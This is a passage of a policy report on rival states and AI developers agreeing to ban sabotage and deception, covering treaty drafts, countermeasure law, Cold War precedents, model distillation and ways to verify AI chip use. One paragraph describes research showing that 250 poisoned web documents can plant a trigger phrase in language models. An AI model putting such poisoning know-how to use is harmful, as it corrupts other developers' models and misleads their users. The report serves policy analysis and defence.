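Their draft therefore lets a member take what it calls Protective Actions, against members or non-members, on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. These can include cyber operations and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members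 promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains open to attack after leaving. Scher and colleagues state these terms explicitly, which many treaties would not do, because they think that a clear threat deters better and that written conditions make abuse harder.

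More ambitious agreements need more force, but a ban on sabotage alone would not need such powers. A and B can leave each other's projects intact even if a third developer makes progress, although that progress may make them more anxious.

### An exception for authorised enforcement

Suppose A's and B's states ban sabotage except to enforce a wider treaty on superintelligence. How much the ban restrains them depends largely on who may invoke the exception. Under MIRI's draft, a single member can act on its own reading of the evidence and face review later. The Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so a state that attacked the other would help judge its own case. The exception would therefore permit nearly all sabotage between those two states.

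Requiring both states to approve any sabotage beforehand would close this gap. Because neither would approve an attack on itself, the rule would in effect ban sabotage between the two main rivals, but they could still act together against a third party. This may be the best available arrangement.

The exception should also cover only acts that a state announces. If a state must announce every act of enforcement, any secret sabotage is a breach, whatever its motive, and a saboteur who is caught cannot claim to have been enforcing the treaty. The drawback is that a warning gives the target time to hide or copy its work. MIRI's draft lets a state delay its statement until "security permits". That is understandable, but the delay would need a fixed limit, perhaps a few days. Otherwise, a state could keep an attack secret indefinitely and call it enforcement only when it was discovered.

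### Notice, proportion and reversibility

Each rival would still need some way to respond to a breach by the other. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out international law's rules for this in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under these rules, a countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state has already broken one. A state needs no such justification for an act that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid.

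According to the Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures*, an injured state may take countermeasures only to make the offending state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand that the offender comply, and must offer to negotiate. It may not use force or direct its response at a third country. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, leave both states able to resume their normal obligations afterwards.

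Suppose B's state has corrupted data at A and set A's work back two weeks. A's state would present its evidence and demand that B's state stop and pay compensation. If B's state refused, A's state might suspend a treaty under which it supplied B with chips, and resume deliveries once B's state complied. Erasing a model that B had spent months training would be much harder to defend, because B couldn't get that time back. The law doesn't require a response in kind, but a response that concerns the same or a closely related obligation is more likely to count as proportionate.

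A state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken belief acts "at its peril", in the commentary's words. If B's state turns out to be innocent, A's state has itself broken the law and may owe compensation. Unlike MAIM, this rule gives A's state a reason to wait for good evidence.

A preventive strike under MAIM would not qualify as a countermeasure, because a state that trains a powerful AI system has usually broken no obligation to anyone. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it covers attacks that have not yet begun. It is even less clear that it covers a computer program that might one day make such attacks possible. If a treaty prohibited recursion, a state that carried it out would be in breach, and non-military countermeasures would be permitted, but military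 ones would not.

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft treaty | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a response | A bid for dominance through AI | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | An earlier breach that injured the responding state |
| Who decides | Each state | Each member, with a review afterwards | The injured state, which is liable if it is wrong |
| Openness | Covert sabotage allowed | Public statement, possibly delayed | Demand and offer of talks beforehand |
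| Military force | Possible at the top of the ladder | Allowed as a last resort | Not allowed |

### When the threat would do better than a ban

A threat deters only if the target can escape it by complying. If B's state expects sabotage whatever it does, it gains nothing by stopping short of a recursion and may as well hurry. MAIM therefore needs its own ban on sabotaging any project below the line. The remaining dispute is whether states should also give up sabotaging projects above the line, where each state would otherwise decide for itself whether to act.

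States should keep sabotage available as a deterrent only if doing so prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a successful bid for dominance and a major war would be equally bad. If the threat of sabotage lowers the chance of a successful bid from 10 to 4 per cent and adds a 2 per cent chance of war, states should keep it. If it lowers the chance only to 8 per cent and adds a 5 per cent chance of war, they would be safer with the ban.

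The first pair of figures would be nearer the truth only if a recursion would bring a decisive lead and rivals could recognise the recursion months before that lead emerged. Their sabotage would also have to delay the project long enough for negotiations, and the target would have to negotiate instead of retaliating. Nobody has shown that all these conditions would hold together, and the surprise over DeepSeek suggests that rivals might not recognise a recursion early enough. The case for the threat would be much stronger if a state refused all inspection despite good evidence that a recursion was under way there. It would also be stronger if milder pressure had already failed.

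## Can forbidden methods be told from permitted ones?

A and B have to describe the methods they give up clearly enough for each to recognise a breach by the other. Armies faced this problem long before AI developers did, because many harmful or misleading acts are lawful in war.

### False surrenders and dummy tanks

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The text, as reproduced by Case Matrix Network, defines perfidy as leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intention to betray that trust. Its examples are pretending to surrender or negotiate under a white flag, pretending to be wounded or a civilian, and using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What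 Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* describes a soldier who feigns a wound and then kills the person who comes to help.

The same article allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing any such protection. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An army may therefore set up inflatable tanks and broadcast false orders about where to attack.

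False surrenders and dummy tanks both deceive the enemy, but they have different effects afterwards. After a few false surrenders, soldiers may start shooting people who really are surrendering, while a few dummy tanks just make them look harder at the next tank. The law protects a handful of signals on which lives depend and doesn't require armies to be honest about anything else.

Even this short list is partly disputed. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has never ratified it, and the US military's manual, which CCDCOE cites, suggests that abusing an enemy's confidence only to capture him may be lawful. *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that states have defined the offence ever more narrowly, so that a principle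 soldiers once understood as a matter of honour now suits lawyers better than combatants.

A and B could copy the approach and forbid lies only where each side needs to believe the other's later, true messages. Suppose B uses the line that the US and Chinese governments have agreed for AI incidents to warn A falsely that one of its models has escaped. A might then ignore the next warning, which could be real. Sending saboteurs disguised as safety inspectors would do similar damage, because A would stop admitting inspectors. But if B published forged test results to upset A's schedule, that would count as a permitted ruse. This rule is much narrower than a ban on deception, and A would have to keep distrusting B's publications, but each side would find it easier to tell when the other had broken it.

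### Two agreements from one summit

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both broad and narrow wording within four days of each other. On 29 May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a declaration on how their countries would behave towards each other. *Basic Principles of Relations*, as reproduced by the American Presidency Project, commits them to restraint and to doing their utmost to avoid military confrontation. It also rejects efforts to obtain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly". That phrase could describe most of what rival superpowers do, and the declaration gives no example of a violation.

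American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* reports that Soviet officials drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. It judges that the declaration glossed over the rivalry's central conflicts. Each side could read its own complaints into the text. In a February 1973 article, excerpted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, contrasted the clause with the American belief in "military superiority". Many Americans thought the clause should restrain Soviet policy in the developing world, and felt cheated when Moscow backed Cuban troops in Angola in 1975. Soviet leaders did not regard support for allies there as a breach.

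The two governments repeated the clause in 1973, in principles for arms talks recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series. The clause did not prevent a dangerous confrontation that October, when the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the Middle East and the United States raised its nuclear alert level. By the time Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the declaration had little influence on either side.

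The other agreement dealt with encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. In the late 1960s, ships from the two sides had bumped into each other and aircraft had made threatening passes. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them, shining lights on their bridges and performing aerobatics over them. The parties must normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. They report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them.

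Some of its wording is less exact. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) quotes a clause telling surveillance ships to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch. To a sailor, embarrassing a ship means getting in its way, though the word sounds vague. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to its being managed by naval officers on both sides instead of career diplomats.

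The agreement kept working after the Basic Principles had lost their force. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that American officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when Soviet harassment formed a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.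 In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### How much the wording explains

The same governments made both agreements in the same week, so the general warmth of their relations can't explain why one lasted longer. But the agreements also covered very different things, because neither navy gained much from collisions, while both governments badly wanted advantages over each other. Even if the two sides had managed to write a list of forbidden acts in Angola, it might have failed too.

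*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) attributes the naval agreement mainly to fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance, and better political relations. Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most. They also report that incidents fell sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement, and rose again in 1970. The agreement's wording therefore cannot explain all of the later decline. Lehman was also assessing an agreement that he was responsible for making work.

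In 1998 the United States and China made a maritime agreement that lacked the detailed rules of the US-Soviet one. The Americans wanted to use it to discuss procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader military and political questions. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two countries suspended military contacts for more than a year.

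Redden and Saunders argue that vague wording did not cause this failure, because other international rules for ships, together with established practice for aircraft, were already clear enough to prevent dangerous encounters. China sometimes ignored them to discourage surveillance near its coast, which it considered illegal and the United States considered routine. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* similarly argues that Washington and Moscow had a common interest in free navigation that Washington and Beijing lack.

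Precise wording seems to help rivals who already want to avoid a particular kind of harm. They can complain about an act without accusing the other side of general bad faith, and correct it while still disagreeing about everything else. Drafting the wording also forces them to discover where they disagree. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the 1972 agreement has no rules for submarine encounters because the United States refused to include them, but the two navies agreed on the rest.

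### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 has more in common with the Basic Principles. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

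A limit could require human involvement in every military decision or only in launching major operations. Only the first version would require it when an AI system chooses the route of an unarmed supply drone.

The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the two leaders. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China could therefore depart from Bessent's version without contradicting anything it has published.

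Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work or how anyone will monitor it. The two governments also haven't defined "major" or said how much a human has to do. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 targets and an officer approves them all in an hour, spending 36 seconds on each. The officer was involved in every decision but may not have had time to find a mistake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

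The governments could be more specific. For each attack outside their own territory, they might require a named officer to see the evidence for the target and then approve or refuse the attack. They could exempt systems that shoot down incoming missiles, because those systems may have only seconds to act. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

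Even with better definitions, compliance would be hard to observe. China cannot see whether an American officer examined a target or just pressed a button, whereas a captain can see another ship aim its guns at his. If both sides kept records of approvals, inspectors might examine them after an incident, but armed forces would be reluctant to show a rival how they choose targets. At present the understanding is useful mainly as a starting point for negotiators, and it gives neither government much basis for accusing the other of a breach.

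### Theft, deception or competition

American and Chinese AI companies also disagree about distilling competitors' models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In January 2025 OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, said it had seen signs that DeepSeek might have distilled its models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic, another US developer, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running large campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but it did not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbade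 customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models.

In material accompanying its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied deliberately including text generated by OpenAI's models in the training it described. But it said that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. This statement came before Anthropic's accusation and does not settle it. Critics add that the American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

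Whether distillation is theft depends partly on what the distiller took. Distillation leaves the original model intact, and a company that sells answers to any customer can't easily call each one a trade secret. US trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and a company might argue that millions of answers together reveal something valuable that no ordinary customer would learn. The 2015 US-China pledge against commercial cyber theft would not clearly settle the matter, since it concerned what governments do or knowingly support.

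Deception is easier to identify because it depends on how the distiller got access. B deceives A about who is using the model if it opens accounts under false names and hides its location, but it deceives nobody if it collects A's answers from public web pages. If B signs up under its own name and breaks A's terms, the main wrong is a breach of contract, although B may have deceived A if it never meant to keep the terms.

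B does not damage A's project in any of these cases, so distillation is not sabotage. A and B could forbid false identities and leave the question of ownership to courts and trade negotiators. The conduct Anthropic alleges, if it occurred, would then break the rule, but not every use of a rival's answers would. A would still lose some of its lead to lawful copying, so it might want to limit access to its models.

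### A short ban and five tests

A ban on sabotage has to specify an act, a target and an intention, along with any exceptions. A first draft might read:

> No party may damage, alter or disable a rival's AI equipment, software, data or training runs, or get anyone else to do so, in order to set back the rival's project. This does not apply if the owner consents, or if both parties have approved and announced the act beforehand.

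The exception for consent allows a company to hire outsiders to test its security. The other exception permits jointly authorised enforcement against a third party.

Suppose A breaks into B's data centre and changes the settings of a training run so that it fails. The draft plainly forbids this, but A could say that it was only spying and that its software crashed the run by accident. B would find that hard to disprove, so the ban should make any party that enters a rival's systems without permission responsible for the damage, even though espionage itself would remain outside the ban. The ban should also cover attacks on the electricity and cooling a data centre relies on, because otherwise A could wreck the run without touching B's computers.

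Poisoned public data exposes a larger gap. Developers take much of their training text from the web, so A could publish pages designed to corrupt any model trained on them. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could make models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. A would have altered only its own web pages, and B would have copied them itself. The ban therefore has to cover data that a party corrupts expecting a rival to use it.

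That addition could also prohibit some forms of self-defence. If A suspects that some customers are distilling its model for B, it might send them subtly wrong answers, which would ruin B's training data and mislead any honest customers A had misidentified. A can protect itself by closing the accounts instead. If A insists on keeping the tactic, the parties could allow it where A has publicly warned that unauthorised users may receive altered answers, because B can then choose not to use the model.

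Suppose A hires away B's twelve best engineers at once by doubling their pay, which delays B's next model by six months. This is competition, even if A intended the delay and however much it hurts B, because people aren't B's property and may change jobs. Intent to harm a rival cannot by itself make an act sabotage. But if A pays the engineers to erase B's files before they leave, A has broken the ban by having someone else damage B's data.

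Export controls can delay a project even longer. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The draft permits such controls because refusing to supply something does not damage what a rival already has. It would forbid A's state from selling chips with a hidden fault or switching off chips that B had bought.

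It is less clear whether a state should be allowed to cut off access to rented computers. If A's state forces a provider to cut off B halfway through a training run, B may lose the run just as it would in a cyberattack. A notice period, perhaps 30 days, would give B time to save its work while still letting A's state end B's access.

Finally, suppose B claims that its model can design a working computer chip unaided, when engineers corrected every design. A believes the claim and shifts half its budget to catching up. B has deceived A but has not damaged anything the draft protects, so the case belongs under a rule on deception. If A and B adopted the narrow version of that rule, modelled on perfidy, they would permit the claim in an advertisement but forbid it in a declaration to inspectors.

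After these changes the ban would read:

> No party may deliberately damage, alter or disable a rival's AI equipment, software, data or training runs, or the power and cooling they need, or get anyone else to do so. No party may corrupt goods or data that it expects a rival to use, unless it has publicly warned that unauthorised users may receive altered data. A party that enters a rival's systems without permission is responsible for any damage it causes there, intended or not. Hiring a rival's staff, refusing to supply a rival and ending supply with 30 days' notice are not breaches. Acts are also not breaches if the owner consents to them or both parties have approved and announced them beforehand.

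B might still refuse to sign, since an export control could delay it more than a wrecked training run would. But if the parties forbade every serious harm to a rival, they would again have to give up unilateral advantage.

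## Can a rival's declarations be checked?

Two rivals that agree not to lie to inspectors still need a way to catch each other lying. Verification lets each side check the other's declarations instead of trusting them. But a rival with something to hide can disable the monitoring equipment or disguise its activities. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed both dangers in a treaty they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

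### A treaty that protected the satellites

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) at first allowed each side missile defences in only two areas, with no more than 100 launchers in each. Under Article XII, each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", which chiefly meant satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede them with "deliberate concealment measures". The accompanying Interim Agreement on offensive missiles repeats both promises (text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

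Article XII banned both sabotage and deception, but very narrowly. The Soviet Union could not blind an American satellite that was counting launchers or hide a launcher under a false roof. The article did not cover sabotage of American missile factories or lies about the Soviet grain harvest. Neither side had to change its current building practices, so work already done indoors could stay there. The treaty also set up a commission to discuss ambiguous cases, including unintended interference with monitoring, so either government could raise a possible accident without accusing the other of cheating.

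In 1983 American satellites detected a breach of the treaty when they found the Soviet Union building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars of this kind only along the edge of each country, facing outwards. The Soviet government did not admit the breach until 1989. The US think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported signs that the Soviet Union was developing ways to hinder American monitoring. Even so, the United States had a way to find violations of the missile treaty. It had none for the biological weapons ban signed the same year as that treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. The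 missile treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

Satellites suited this treaty because it limited large objects that stand in the open. Satellite images can also reveal a big AI data centre, and its buildings and power lines suggest its size, but the images cannot show what the chips inside are computing. A would need B's cooperation to find that out.

### Six ways to check a declaration

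*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at RAND, examines how states could check one another's AI projects. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The state being checked, B, would declare which models it had trained, what data and code it had used, and how the models had performed in tests. Checking this declaration means confirming that the declared work produced those models and that they have the properties B claims. The other state, A, would also want to know whether B's known data centres had done any other work and whether B had hidden data centres elsewhere.

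Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Each could eventually give good evidence by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would check B's declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | A supplier might tamper with the chips, and insecure ones may need replacing |
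| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Meters record signs of activity such as power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Some technical problems are unsolved, and both sides must trust the computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches confidentially | Few people may know of a breach, and they may be loyal to B |
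| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Employees may lie without giving themselves away |
| National intelligence | A's state spies on B's project | Other states cannot easily confirm what the spies report |

States would need relatively little preparation to start on the three layers that rely on people. But Baker and colleagues think states could probably get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done, including attempts by friendly experts to break the equipment.

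The technical layers are also much better at catching false declarations than at catching sabotage. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to corrupt a rival's data. A record of what thousands of AI chips were doing would not show this, though a whistleblower or a spy might reveal it.

### Counting chips and their working hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, covers three kinds of declaration: where a state's AI chips are, whether it is using them for a large training run, and how its models perform in tests.

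International inspectors could check the location of chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left. This needs no new technology, so it could begin as soon as governments let the inspectors in. Servers around the world could also send signals to a chip and use its response time to work out roughly where it was. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

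A data centre's operator could show that it isn't secretly training a large model by accounting for its chips' working hours. Suppose B's data centre has 10,000 chips, which can work for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. B declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a random selection of the work on computers both sides trust. If they can confirm 6.5 million chip-hours, 700,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 5 million chip-hours couldn't have taken place that month. But if the same gap recurred for eight months, it would add up to 5.6 million chip-hours, enough for such a run, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total.

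Inspectors could instead restrict how fast data moves in and out of small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because that involves sending short pieces of text, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to B's code.

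B might also give the inspectors a weaker model to test than the one it really uses. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can look into. If the model run there has exactly the same code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the one B trained or deployed, the inspectors know they have tested the right model. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and researchers still don't know how to test for many important properties.

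Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research. They also found that physical access could often make up for missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors could accept serious checks much sooner.

### Chips that enforce their own limits

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine several of these checks in one device. Each AI chip would have a separate "guarantee processor" beside it, in an enclosure designed to disable the device if anyone tampered with it. B would declare what the chip was doing, and the processor would confirm the claim to others or block work that broke an agreed rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body approve the design and oversee the factories.

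Rival blocs would not trust processors designed by each other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a device could use one processor from each bloc and lock down if the two gave different answers. Neither bloc could then cheat by building a secret weakness into its own processor. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted around the part that compares the answers, and they might get one by placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

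Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of the sample including at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance rises to 95 per cent with 3,000 altered devices, but is only one in a thousand with a single device. Sampling would therefore be a fairly good defence against a secret training run, which would take many altered devices, but it would almost certainly miss the theft of a finished model, which might take just one.

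A state could also evade the system by diverting approved devices to a secret site, or by making or stockpiling chips without a guarantee processor. The international body would therefore have to register chips and factories. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. They think a basic version could expand fairly quickly, but that high assurance would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

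### Inspecting ten sites out of fifty

Ordinary inspections could begin soonest, so A and B need to know how much these inspections would catch. Suppose B declares 50 data centres, 2 of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that they miss both is 40/50 × 39/49, or about 64 per cent, which leaves about a 36 per cent chance that they visit at least one.

If the breaches continue and the inspectors return three more times, with a new random selection each time, the chance of missing both sites in all four rounds is 0.637⁴, or about 16 per cent. That leaves an 84 per cent chance of visiting at least one. Inspectors would have to visit 30 of the 50 sites in a single round to get nearly the same chance.

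These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit the site. A missile launcher in the wrong place is easy to recognise, but a forbidden training run may look just like a permitted one. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, the chance of detection falls to 19 per cent in one round and 57 per cent in four. Better tools inside the data centre could therefore raise the chance of detection (q in the earlier calculation about restraint) as much as extra visits could.

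The figures also apply only to sites that B has declared. If B leaves both offending data centres off its list, the inspectors will never visit them, however many rounds they make. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, but a hidden data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one.

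Suppose B's country has bought a million chips, according to sales records, and inspectors find 970,000. The missing 30,000 may have broken down, been resold or been moved to a hidden site. The gap is only 3 per cent, but the kind of project that Baker and colleagues want to oversee needs just thousands of chips. A could reasonably ask B to account for the missing chips and to open any building where A's intelligence agencies thought they might be.

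### Inspections that help an attacker

An inspector who can see enough of B's data centre to confirm B's declaration may also see how to wreck the centre. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. A state can ease the fear of secret cheating, which many scholars had blamed, by allowing inspections. But an inspection meant to show that a military base contains no banned weapons may also show how best to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it gives the monitoring side a large military advantage.

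Their model has a monitoring state and an arming state, which can be A's and B's. In each round, B's state can secretly spend k on forbidden work, which has a chance s of succeeding. Everyone learns of a success at once, and A's state notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability t. Let V be what the two states together save by keeping the agreement, which is also the most that A's state can offer as a reward for compliance. Let G be how much better off B's state would be after succeeding than after the agreement collapsed, and let d again be the weight of the next round. Without inspections, an agreement is possible only if:

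d [s + t(1 − s)] V ≥ d s G − k

The left side is the reward that B's state risks losing, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose d = 0.9, s = 0.1, V = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, which makes the right side 8. If spies and satellites give A's state a 20 per cent chance of noticing an attempt, the left side is about 5 and no agreement will hold. Inspections that raised that chance to 50 per cent, and changed nothing else, would raise the left side to nearly 10, which is enough for an agreement to hold.

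But inspections usually have other effects too. Suppose the inspectors' reports would let A's state gain 30 by attacking B's data centres, while keeping the agreement would give it at most 20. A's state would then do better to attack. B's state can foresee this, so it will refuse to let the inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons programmes to hide. The obstruction left other governments unconvinced that Iraq had ended those programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that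 Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because it feared revealing its own military weaknesses. The powers were more successful at limiting large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

AI looks more like the Iraqi case than like warships or missile launchers. Inspectors in B's data centre would learn where its power and cooling equipment was, which A could use for sabotage, and perhaps how B trains its models, which A could copy. Another difficulty, described in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), is that states want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. The same AI chips can serve hospitals or design weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely at what each chip was doing, which would reveal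 more of B's secrets.

A ban on sabotage would make inspections less dangerous for B, because it matters less if A's inspectors can map B's cooling system when A has promised not to attack it. But B would have to believe that promise before it let the inspectors in. A and B could start with checks that reveal little, such as counting chips, and add more intrusive ones once each had seen the other keep the ban for a while.

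### Checks that reveal only the answer

Engineers hope to ease this trade-off by giving the verifier an answer without revealing the information behind it. A sealed area on a chip could run a test that both sides had approved and report only whether B's model passed. Chips could prove remotely which region they were in without revealing which building. Network taps could send their recordings to a secure computer that reported only whether the recordings matched B's declaration.

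These methods require each side to trust equipment rather than inspectors. B would have to let a sealed device into its most secret building and trust that the device wasn't sending A anything else. A would have to trust that B hadn't altered the device. Both would need secure computers to analyse the results, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The paired processors that Aarne and Petrie describe are promising, but each side's experts would have to spend years trying to break them before a government relied on them for its security.

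Even a perfectly secure check is of little use if it checks the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues note that a state could prove it kept a training run below an agreed size without showing that the limit made anyone safer. If B found a more efficient training method, it could stay within the limit and still build the system that A feared.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. This seems partly right, but a government may be unwilling to negotiate because it thinks it could never check the result, and a working method of checking might change its mind.

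### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Most of this equipment is still being developed, but two American developers have promised to admit outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting such a team whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

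On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first team, from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can remove narrowly defined information, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

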